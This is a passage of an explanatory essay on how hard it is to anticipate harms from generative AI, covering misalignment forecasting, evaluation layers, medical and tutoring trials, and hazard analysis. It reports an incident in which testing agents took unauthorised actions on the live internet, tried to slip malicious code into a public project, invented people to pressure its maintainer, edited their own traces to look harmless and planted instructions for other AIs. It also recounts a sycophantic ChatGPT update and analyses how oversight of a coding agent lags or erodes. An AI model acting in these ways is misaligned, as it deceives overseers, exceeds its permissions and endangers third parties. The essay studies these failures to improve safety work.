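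*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect could be produced but was brittle. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this correction turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the training data, and when the researchers evened out the lengths, the correction was slower and less lasting. Such a dependence is hard to foresee, because a person checking training data for trouble would read what the answers say and would be unlikely to think of measuring their length.

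### Can anyone forecast it now?

Surprising behaviour is weaker evidence that generative AI is hard to anticipate if people soon learn to predict similar cases. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor leading AI models could reliably spot the signals in training data that lead to unintended behaviour. In a larger test, *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues compiled more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase one of these behaviours.

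One way to score forecasters is to measure how often they give a higher probability to a case where the behaviour increased than to a case where it did not. Random guessing scores 50%. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 48% and 65%. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that broke the problem into parts. An AI agent read each dataset and reported any patterns that might corrupt a model. Another step scored how strongly the data encouraged each of the 16 behaviours, and used the highest score to estimate how far the damage would spread. A simple statistical model combined these scores with how often each behaviour had increased in earlier experiments and how prone the target model already was to it. The forecaster picked the right case 80% of the time, on datasets it had not seen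 and on models stronger than any it had learned from.

The forecasting tool relied almost entirely on the spread score, so the best guide to whether a model would become deceptive was whether the data was bad in any direction. The insecure-code experiment had shown roughly the same thing. Downer says that accidents caused by a false belief at least teach engineers something, and here it took about a year and a half to turn the lesson into a forecasting tool.

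The tool is not yet a very good forecaster. When half the cases were increases and half were not, it was right about 70% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134. Only about 22% of the original cases were increases, so predicting 22% every time would have given an error of about 0.17. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match what a model does in conversation. They also had to name the 16 behaviours first, so the tool could not have predicted changes in a behaviour they had not listed.

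### An update that flattered its users

Emergent misalignment was discovered in a laboratory, but in April 2025 OpenAI was surprised by the behaviour of a released product. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the old version.

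OpenAI published an unusually frank account a few days later. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new rating based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main rating, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. This unsafe interaction is much like the one between the ferries and the rental cars, although here all the parts belonged to one company.

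The tests before release measured many things:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. They generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and on answers about topics such as suicide and health.
- A trial with a small number of users recorded their clicks and preferences. They seemed to like the new version.
- Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

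None of OpenAI's release-blocking tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour, and it was researching related problems. Managers approved the release because the metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease. OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was misleading because the fault was flattery, which people enjoy. Asking them whether they liked the new version could only make the update look better. This is another example of Downer's problem of relevance, because the same measure, users' approval, helped to cause the fault and then to hide it.

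### The test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well agents can hack. It did 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

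In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

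AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. Both choices were common practice. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that an agent would conclude it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this clearly necessary for models with safety training.

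AISI says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of the behaviour. But it had considered the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and judged it acceptable, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The dangerous state, in which a capable hacking agent has an open connection and no filter, would have been easy to describe in advance, but AISI did not foresee how far a model would go to finish its task.

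Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It had just reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment had connected those models to the internet, whereas AISI had connected its agents on purpose. At the end of August, Anthropic was still analysing both cases.

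One possible explanation is that the model treated everything as part of a fictional test. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its early analysis was mixed. When someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but it might have done that in a fictional test too. AISI also cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, because it saw only a few events under very specific conditions.

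The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts, although AISI was assessing the agents independently. A tester who ran only one agent would not have discovered that agents could cooperate in this way. An agent also tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might pick them up and carry them out.

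### Were the harms predicted and ignored?

The opposing view is that AI's harms are mostly foreseeable and that companies fail to act on what they know. The sycophancy episode fits this view well. Researchers had been writing about systems that exploit loopholes in their ratings since at least 2016, and had studied flattery in language models before OpenAI's update. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and Shell had the safety information sheet, but neither company turned its knowledge into a test. The AISI incident fits partly. AISI writes that this kind of deception had until recently been "largely theoretical", which means that people had already considered it.

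But people can warn that models might deceive users without knowing which model will do it, in which test, or how persistently. Critics who say that the harms were predicted usually mean that the kind of harm was predicted. Developers also need to know which change to the training will cause it, and the insecure-code experiment and the forecasting scores show that such predictions have been poor. In this respect, generative AI seems harder to anticipate than older technology. An engineer who changes a valve can usually work out which parts of the plant the change will affect, but OpenAI could not work out how training on feedback from a thumbs-up button would affect its model.

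Even so, emergent misalignment is one result, and people heard about it because it was surprising. Expected results seldom appear in *Nature*. For every fine-tuning run that makes a model praise dictators, there may be thousands that do what the developer wanted, and nobody surveys researchers about those. Chen and colleagues designed much of their test data to cause bad behaviour, yet about 78% of the cases they held back for testing showed no clear increase in it.

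Ordinary misbehaviour is also becoming easier to estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that simulating a model's release gave informative estimates of how often it would misbehave afterwards, and that these were better than estimates from conversations chosen to be difficult. The method also worked starting from public collections of chats, so outside researchers could use it without a company's private records.

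Such simulations start from past conversations. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from April 2025 was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. A simulation built on the previous year's chats would have contained fewer of the conversations in which flattery does the most harm.

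## What does testing a generative model on its own leave out?

Most tests of a chatbot, including simulated releases, record what the model writes, but not whether people understand the answer, believe it or act on it. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued that evaluators have to study people and institutions as well as models. An *evaluation* here is any test or study meant to show what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it.

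### Three layers

Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, sort evaluations into three layers. Each takes in more of the system's surroundings than the one before:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Main methods | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The model's answers, training data and filters | Fixed tests, human raters, deliberate attacks | The model's developer |
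| **Human interaction** | How people use the system and what it does to them | Experiments, user research, observation of real use | The company that builds the product |
| **Systemic impact** | Effects on institutions, the economy and the environment | Pilot projects, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and outside specialists |

Drawing on Leveson's work on system safety, Weidinger and colleagues argue that safety is an emergent property, so whether a capability does harm depends on context. A model that invents convincing quotations may be useful to a novelist and harmful to someone reading the news.

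Evaluators can work on the layers in any order. An economist can forecast a model's effect on jobs before anyone has built it, and a developer can check its factual accuracy again years after release. One study can also cover two layers. A tester who tries to extract dangerous instructions learns both what the model will produce and how hard it would be for an ordinary user to get it.

The framework shares a premise with STPA, which engineers have also applied to AI, but it has no comparable procedure for finding hazards. Evaluators start from a list of known risks, which Weidinger and colleagues group into six areas, including misinformation, malicious use and environmental damage. The researchers also recommend some open-ended probing to find unexpected risks. Otherwise, the three layers help evaluators learn how listed risks develop in use but do little to reveal unlisted ones.

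### False medical advice at each layer

At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a model's medical answers are wrong. They can compare the answers with a reference work, ask doctors to grade them, or give the model a licensing exam. Bean, Payne and colleagues say in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams.

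Evaluators have to turn a broad idea such as "misinformation" into something they can count, and they can easily count the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotypes that included the harmless pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". Medical knowledge also changes, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, so a test's answer key goes out of date. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) treat evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, and want people with different perspectives to help decide what the concepts mean.

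Whether a model's answer helps or misleads someone depends on whether they believe it and read it correctly, which evaluators study at the human interaction layer. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial at this layer, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what condition might be responsible and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or rest at home. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

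| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the models** | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Existing medical tests and simulated patients had not predicted these problems.

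Accuracy at identifying conditions fell by about 60 percentage points once people were involved, and no test of the models alone would have revealed that drop. But in choosing a course of action, which matters more to a sick person, the models by themselves were right only slightly more than half the time. A capability test that asked what the patient should do would have found much of that weakness without any volunteers, so part of what exam scores leave out depends on what the exam asks.

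The trial has limits too. It found that the chatbots failed to help, not that they did harm. The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better than someone reading about one. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details.

At the systemic layer, an evaluator would ask what happens when millions of people get medical advice from a generative model. The effect depends partly on local institutions. A false claim about a vaccine probably does less damage in a town where people can easily ask a nurse. Evaluators could compare places where a product is available with places where it is not. Researchers have done this for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, by comparing activity in places with different levels of access to an AI system. A similar study could examine health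 forums.

Remedies also need to be evaluated at the upper layers. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that when false or machine-written posts are labelled, readers may find the unlabelled posts more believable. Checking only whether the labels are accurate would not reveal this effect.

### What evaluators were studying in 2023

The same group at Google DeepMind also surveyed the safety evaluations that researchers and companies had published. The final version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), reviews more than 200 evaluations dating from January 2018 to mid-December 2023 and identifies three gaps.

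First, most evaluations covered only text output. Four dealt with audio and none with video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed.

The second gap was in the risks covered, with few evaluations examining malicious use, threats to people's autonomy, or social and environmental damage. Even in the most popular area, toxic content and unfair representation, the focus was narrow. Of 95 evaluations in this area, 23% measured bias by how strongly a model linked men and women with particular occupations. Two of the best-known tests of this kind began as checks on whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers reused them to measure bias in general, and later researchers applied the same idea to images. Religion, age, disability and social class received much less attention.

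The third gap was context, since most evaluations looked only at the model. Using the same survey, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fewer than 6% of the evaluations considered how people interact with AI, and fewer than 10% considered wider contextual factors.

These figures cover published work in English, and Rauh and colleagues didn't judge its quality. Companies often test products on users without publishing the results, so the survey probably understates how much work on human interaction was done. But outsiders could not learn from the unpublished studies.

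### What has been done since

*Toward an evaluation science* also draws on the history of medicines, aircraft and cars to recommend tests that track real-world performance, measures that evaluators keep revising, and permanent institutions to do the work. Car safety measures have been revised in this way. Regulators first tried to reduce drivers' mistakes through licences and laws against drunk driving. As deaths continued to rise, they turned to how well a car protects the people inside it, and in Europe they later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, an evaluator might learn from users that a model's computer code works but that people misunderstand it, and then add a test of whether the code is easy to read.

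Developers' own reports on their models have covered bias and environmental costs less over time. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders. It scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. One developer told the researchers that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

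Reuel and colleagues scored how much evaluators reported but did not assess whether their methods were sound. They also excluded effects on people and society, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. Their survey therefore can't show whether the context gap of 2023 has narrowed, but it does show that developers were still reporting little even on subjects they could study in-house.

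The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried testing AI applications in context through a programme called ARIA, designed to examine the same applications in three ways. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks what an application can do, red teaming subjects it to attack, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary circumstances. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

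The applications were meant to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or help plan a trip. Each task stood in for something more serious. The plot, for instance, represented private or dangerous information. In field tests, people used an application until they felt they had what they needed, then answered questions such as how likely they were to cook the recommended meal.

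NIST (2025) published example scores for one application in each job. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trip planner** | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| **Television guide** | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| **Meal planner** | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, because the tasks differ. For the same application, model testing made the meal planner look more than twice as risky as field testing did, and the television guide about half as risky. The fixed prompts may explain the first difference. Testers asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions that suited a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and someone who liked raw meat, and finally asked why there was no cheese. Ordinary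 users presumably made fewer awkward demands. The fixed test therefore measured something other than typical use, though it was still a reasonable test, since somebody with a nut allergy will eventually use the product.

The scores also depend on who gives them. In the field tests, people who used the meal planner rated it less risky (2.03) than the trained annotators who read the conversations (3.56), but users rated the television guide riskier (5.00) than annotators did (3.58). Annotators sometimes could not tell whether an application had broken its rules, and in the first round 111 of their 741 answers to that question were "unable to determine". NIST is still working on ways to measure the uncertainty in the scores, so some of these differences may be noise. ARIA's field tests are also staged tasks, and nobody in the pilot examined effects on society.

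### Do trials in different settings agree?

Trials of AI tutors give sharply different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks in which teachers led pupils in using Google's tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low found that middle-school pupils in Tennessee seldom used the AI tutor in their maths software and gained about as much as pupils elsewhere had gained from the software without it.

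A *standard deviation* measures how spread out a group's scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student outscores about half the group. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations raises that share to about 60%, and a loss of 0.37 lowers it to about 36%.

Researchers use standard deviations to put different tests on one scale, but the scale partly depends on the group. A gain of five marks is half a standard deviation in a class where the standard deviation is 10 marks, and a quarter in a class where it is 20. The trials also measured different outcomes. One used maths scores and another used final grades, which may reflect coursework and an instructor's marking habits. The students differed in age and country, and used the tutors in different ways. Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's product.

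The difference of 0.63 standard deviations between the two figures therefore cannot be taken as the effect of a teacher's guidance. Each trial had a comparison group, so each is reasonable evidence about its own setting. Together they show that a result from one setting may not hold in another, but not which difference between the settings was responsible. Researchers could find out by giving the same tutor to similar classes and having teachers lead its use in only some of them. Testing how well the tutor solves equations could not answer this, because its score would be the same in every classroom.

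The evidence on persuasion is easier to compare, because one study measured the effects of both a single conversation and eight weeks of exposure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. When an economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

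An evaluator who saw only the 21 might greatly overestimate how many minds eight weeks of exposure would change. The two conditions differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot could address it only when the subject came up, and people may ignore an argument that appears while they are asking about something else. The study shows that a strong effect in a concentrated session can almost vanish in ordinary use. It doesn't show that people resist hidden persuasion in general, or that a chatbot would have so little effect on a subject they know nothing about.

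### Are the upper layers too slow and costly?

A developer with a release date has several reasons to test only at the capability layer. Studies of people cost money and take months, and the model may be out of date before they finish. Their results are hard to attribute to one model. Worst of all, the studies may reveal harm only after people have been exposed to it.

Capability tests can rule out some kinds of deliberate misuse. For example, no one can learn to make a nerve agent from a model that cannot explain how, however skilfully they ask. But the tests cannot rule out harm from misunderstanding, because a patient can come away with the wrong diagnosis even from a model that can identify the right one.

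The complaint about speed is partly justified, because the models in the medical trial were about two years old when the results appeared, so its percentages are a poor guide to the latest products. But people change more slowly than software, and if patients leave out important symptoms when they talk to a machine, the next model's designers need to know. Simulation is faster, and Williams and colleagues found that it can estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. It is less useful for predicting what people will do with the answers, as the failure of simulated patients shows.

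Cost depends largely on the size of the effect that researchers need to detect. Suppose they ask two groups a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference by the usual statistical standard. If d is the difference as a fraction, each group needs about 4/d² people:

- for a shift of 21 percentage points, 4/0.21² ≈ 91 people
- for a shift of 1 percentage point, 4/0.01² = 40,000 people

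Researchers can recruit fewer volunteers if they also ask for people's views beforehand, but small effects remain expensive to find. These effects can still matter, since a shift of one percentage point among 100 million users would be about a million people. This is the strongest argument for studying whole populations after release, which costs less per person than recruiting volunteers.

Capability testing can also be expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the rest. They suggest that evaluators who can't study every use should begin with high-risk ones such as medicine, law, education and finance. That is sensible, although it would have missed ChatGPT's flattery in general conversation.

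Attribution is the hardest problem. Trust in newspapers may fall for a dozen reasons while chatbots are spreading, and most chatbot users can choose from several. Economists deal with this by looking for *natural experiments*, in which an outside event, such as a change in the law, gives one group access to a technology and not another. Weidinger and colleagues concede that such events are rare and that using them requires strong assumptions. Even a good natural experiment will usually show only the effect of chatbots in general. That may be enough for a government deciding whether to fund fact-checkers, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model will learn more from studies of its own users.

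The last objection, that the evidence comes too late, applies mainly to the systemic layer. Researchers can study human interaction before release without endangering anyone, as in the medical trial, which used invented patients. Hospitals and schools can try a system on a small scale under close supervision. Evaluators can also study the effects of similar technologies, or forecast which jobs a model could affect.

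None of these substitutes is as good as evidence from widespread use. A forecast that a model can do half of a translator's tasks doesn't show whether she will translate twice as much or lose her job. A pilot may also mislead because the effects change when everyone adopts the system. Pupils at one school may win more university places by using AI to improve their applications, but the total number of places won't grow if every school does the same. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluation will always miss some harms, so companies also need to monitor their systems after release and be ready to withdraw them.

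## What does hazard analysis find when it is applied to generative AI?

Monitoring an AI system after release detects harms only once they have begun. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for harms before they begin, and researchers have now tried some of its methods on AI. The two cases detailed enough to judge are software that generates images from text and an AI agent that engineers at an AI company use to change the company's own code.

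### Pictures for a storyboard

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands, to three systems. The first was a program that a Dutch team was developing to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. The second was a Canadian team's use of reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third, and the only generative one, was text-to-image software, which some artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

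The text-to-image case builds on *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models. The lead author then applied both FMEA and STPA to three parts of the system, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method for each part. They call this an illustration, not a full analysis.

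In the 2024 study, Rismani and colleagues began with six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. None of these involves death, but STPA defines a loss broadly enough to include them.

Next they drew the system's boundaries around three places where people make decisions: the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with other software, and an artist's use of the finished product. They did not draw one around the inside of the model. Developers choose its data and structure but do not control what it learns, and sometimes do not understand it.

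The analysis included a list of hazards and a control structure for each system boundary. One hazard in an artist's use of generative AI was a video that spreads false and harmful information. In the control structure for training data, an analyst responsible for the product's ethics gives safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists.

One unsafe control action is choosing the wrong threshold for the safety filters around the model. A filter typically scores each prompt or picture for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks it if the score passes the threshold. If the developers choose the wrong threshold, harmful prompts can reach the model or harmful pictures can reach the user. A stricter threshold would also block more harmless pictures, which an artist might count as a loss of creativity, so preventing one loss on the list can cause another.

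The last step is to explain how developers might come to make bad choices. In one loss scenario, the analyst has no time to review the data and write the requirements before the launch date. In another, the people building the model use data that a different group collected earlier, and the two groups give each other no feedback. The control structure for training data also lacked feedback from the data scientists to the analyst, so the analyst could send requirements and never learn whether the data met them. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a formal step for approving data.

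Testing only the finished model might reveal the harmful pictures but would not reveal the missing feedback. Few people in the industry would be surprised that launch dates leave too little time for reviews, so the analysis is more useful for connecting that familiar complaint to a particular filter and a particular person who needed more time.

The list of losses also limited what the analysts could find. They linked the false video only to quality and reputation, which matter mainly to the people who make the video. The list does not clearly cover viewers who believe it. It also has no obvious entry for artists whose pictures were used as training data without their agreement, although the 2023 study mentions artists' concern about this.

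### What they had to adapt

The handbook's four steps worked with few changes. The biggest change was in choosing losses, because people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful, whereas engineers agree that an aircraft should not crash. Rismani and colleagues therefore recommend starting from published lists of AI harms, the relevant industry's rules and consultation with the people affected. They group losses under safety, performance and social harm.

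They also sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, bad design decisions or misuse, and poor communication between teams. This blurs the useful distinction between an unsafe command and a correct command that has no effect. For example, they class an insulin pump that cannot release the dose a patient needs as a malfunction. An analyst following the handbook would usually treat that as a correct command that has no effect, and would look for it in the last step of the analysis.

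The sepsis program raised the question of whether the machine or the person is in charge, which does not arise with most valves or motors. The program gives doctors feedback if they may ignore its warnings, but it directs them if the hospital requires them to act. Because the same software can have a different control structure in each hospital, an analyst has to know the hospital's rules.

Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience to write PHASE, a guideline for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried a draft, which is little evidence that others can use it well. The researchers also acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback does not capture collaboration or social influence well.

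### A coding agent inside an AI company

In the second case, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an invented AI company whose engineers ask an agent to write and run code on the company's internal systems. The researchers based the company on the published safety policies and reports of real developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws in California and the European Union.

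They defined *loss of control* as people no longer being able to reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already had monitoring, human review of code, limits on what the agent could access, and ways for staff to report problems, and asked what could still go wrong.

The eight hazards in the analysis include an agent with more access than its task needs, safeguards that do not match the model's real abilities, and an agent that acts too fast for anyone to detect and stop a problem. The analysis used STPA, FRAM and a third method, STECA, to look for ways these hazards could arise.

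### Finding the missing roles with STECA

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from Cody Fleming's 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checks the plan for a system before anyone has designed it. The plan is often a *concept of operations*, which describes who will run the system and how. For each command in the plan, the analyst asks who gives it, what it controls and what feedback that person or machine receives. The analyst also checks whether someone is responsible for every safety task and whether the controllers coordinate with one another. Any question the plan leaves unanswered counts as a finding.

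AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They listed 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The sources describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, and many of the gaps in those areas concern whether a control is fast enough or covers enough. The sources give much less detail about who sets the policies.

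Four control actions had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or replacing a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if there is an imminent threat, 24 hours

California law requires the risk summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might reasonably expect to find out who is responsible for them. But a real company may have assigned all four roles without saying so publicly. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that the roles are missing from the published record.

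The same gap appears with the technical controls, where the sources describe mechanisms that limit the agent's access and commands, but not who writes the rules those mechanisms enforce. Human reviewers check code changes one at a time, so they may approve a hundred reasonable changes without noticing their combined effect.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can expand the use of a model before its full audit, while nobody named can reduce it. But according to their own table, that executive can also "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys a model, which weakens the claim. The gap seems to be only that no named person has the job of pulling back a model already in use. That is still a serious omission, because a company would need to make this decision fastest.

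In a second pass, the analysts compare the plan's requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They mark each requirement as met, violated or unknown. The unknowns are useful because a regulator could turn each one into a question for a company.

### The right order, too late

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues simplified the company to three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the agent, an engineer gives it tasks, and the agent writes code and runs commands. They found 22 unsafe control actions among seven commands. In the one they discuss most, the safety team stops the agent after it has produced something harmful.

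In this scenario, every part of the system can work, yet the correct order to stop the agent comes too late to prevent the harm. The monitor may detect the problem, but its report waits in a queue. Or the team may know at once that it should stop the agent, but need someone else's approval under company procedure. In the public descriptions, about 30 minutes pass between an agent finishing an exchange and a person reviewing it. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds (an invented figure), it will take 180 more actions in that time.

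A more reliable stop button would not help, because the problem is speed. The same was true at Moerdijk, where the relief valves were working but too slow. Carlucci and colleagues derive the requirement that oversight be faster than the agent in anything that affects safety. If it is not, the system must slow the agent down or hold its changes back until the reviewers catch up.

Stopping the agent may not be enough either, since other automated systems may already have picked up its code. The company also needs to be able to trace and undo the agent's changes.

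For all seven commands, Carlucci and colleagues left blank the column for commands that stop too soon or last too long. Yet one command replaces the agent's output with that of a more trusted model, and the safety team could easily switch back before it understood the fault. The analysis omits this unsafe action, and Carlucci and colleagues say that their results cover only some of those a full study would find.

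### Safeguards that weaken through ordinary use

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions for FRAM. Four are the everyday activities of giving the agent tasks, writing the code, accepting the code into the company's systems, and monitoring. The other two are providing computers and setting policy.

The most worrying of the four patterns starts with policy, which shapes all the everyday activities. For example, staff might grant a few exceptions to the access rules, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each choice is a sensible response to the same pressure to work faster, but together they weaken the safeguards at once, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. This is closer to Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary of safe operation than to the sudden coincidences Hollnagel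 had in mind.

A sudden change can also open a gap. If the company upgrades its model overnight, the agent's behaviour changes, but the monitoring is still adjusted to the old behaviour.

The other two patterns concern the independence of checks on an agent's work. The agent's code gradually becomes part of the code and tests that people use to judge its later work, so a mistake it makes repeatedly may end up in the tests that should catch it. Reviewers also receive the agent's explanation with its code. Those who read the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of asking whether the code is a good idea. Railway staff who trusted the "doors locked" light made a similar mistake.

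Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. These rejections are reassuring, because a method that accepted every idea could produce any number of patterns.

FRAM usually assumes that machines vary little, but an AI agent can respond differently to the same request. Carlucci and colleagues had to override this assumption, and suggest that FRAM may need a new category for things that are neither human nor conventional machines. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

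They also could not watch anyone at work, as Steiner had watched train drivers. Public documents describe only work as imagined, so all four patterns are plausible guesses about what happens inside these companies.

### Can a language model do the work?

Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to write about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and another to group them into 35 types. They warn that using the models may have skewed which possibilities they considered.

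Analysts want the help because even a small system can take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in four ways, and each of those has four scenarios, the analyst may have to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios.

Early trials of ChatGPT for hazard analysis went badly. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked it for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. It listed broken components, such as a faulty cooling system, but the handbook requires states of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. After 22 rounds of expert correction and about two hours, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards, while people had listed three for similar satellites. Thomas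 estimates that a person new to STPA needs at most 50 minutes, including time to learn the method, and one to three rounds of correction.

ChatGPT also produced confident statements that it had followed the handbook when it had not. Thomas thought most of its wrong answers would have looked reasonable to someone without training, which makes it least suitable for the beginners who are most eager to use it. He used simple prompts, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2024, so his timings no longer mean much, but his point about beginners does not depend on them.

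Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to do STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers. The second fault is serious in STPA, where each step depends on the one before.

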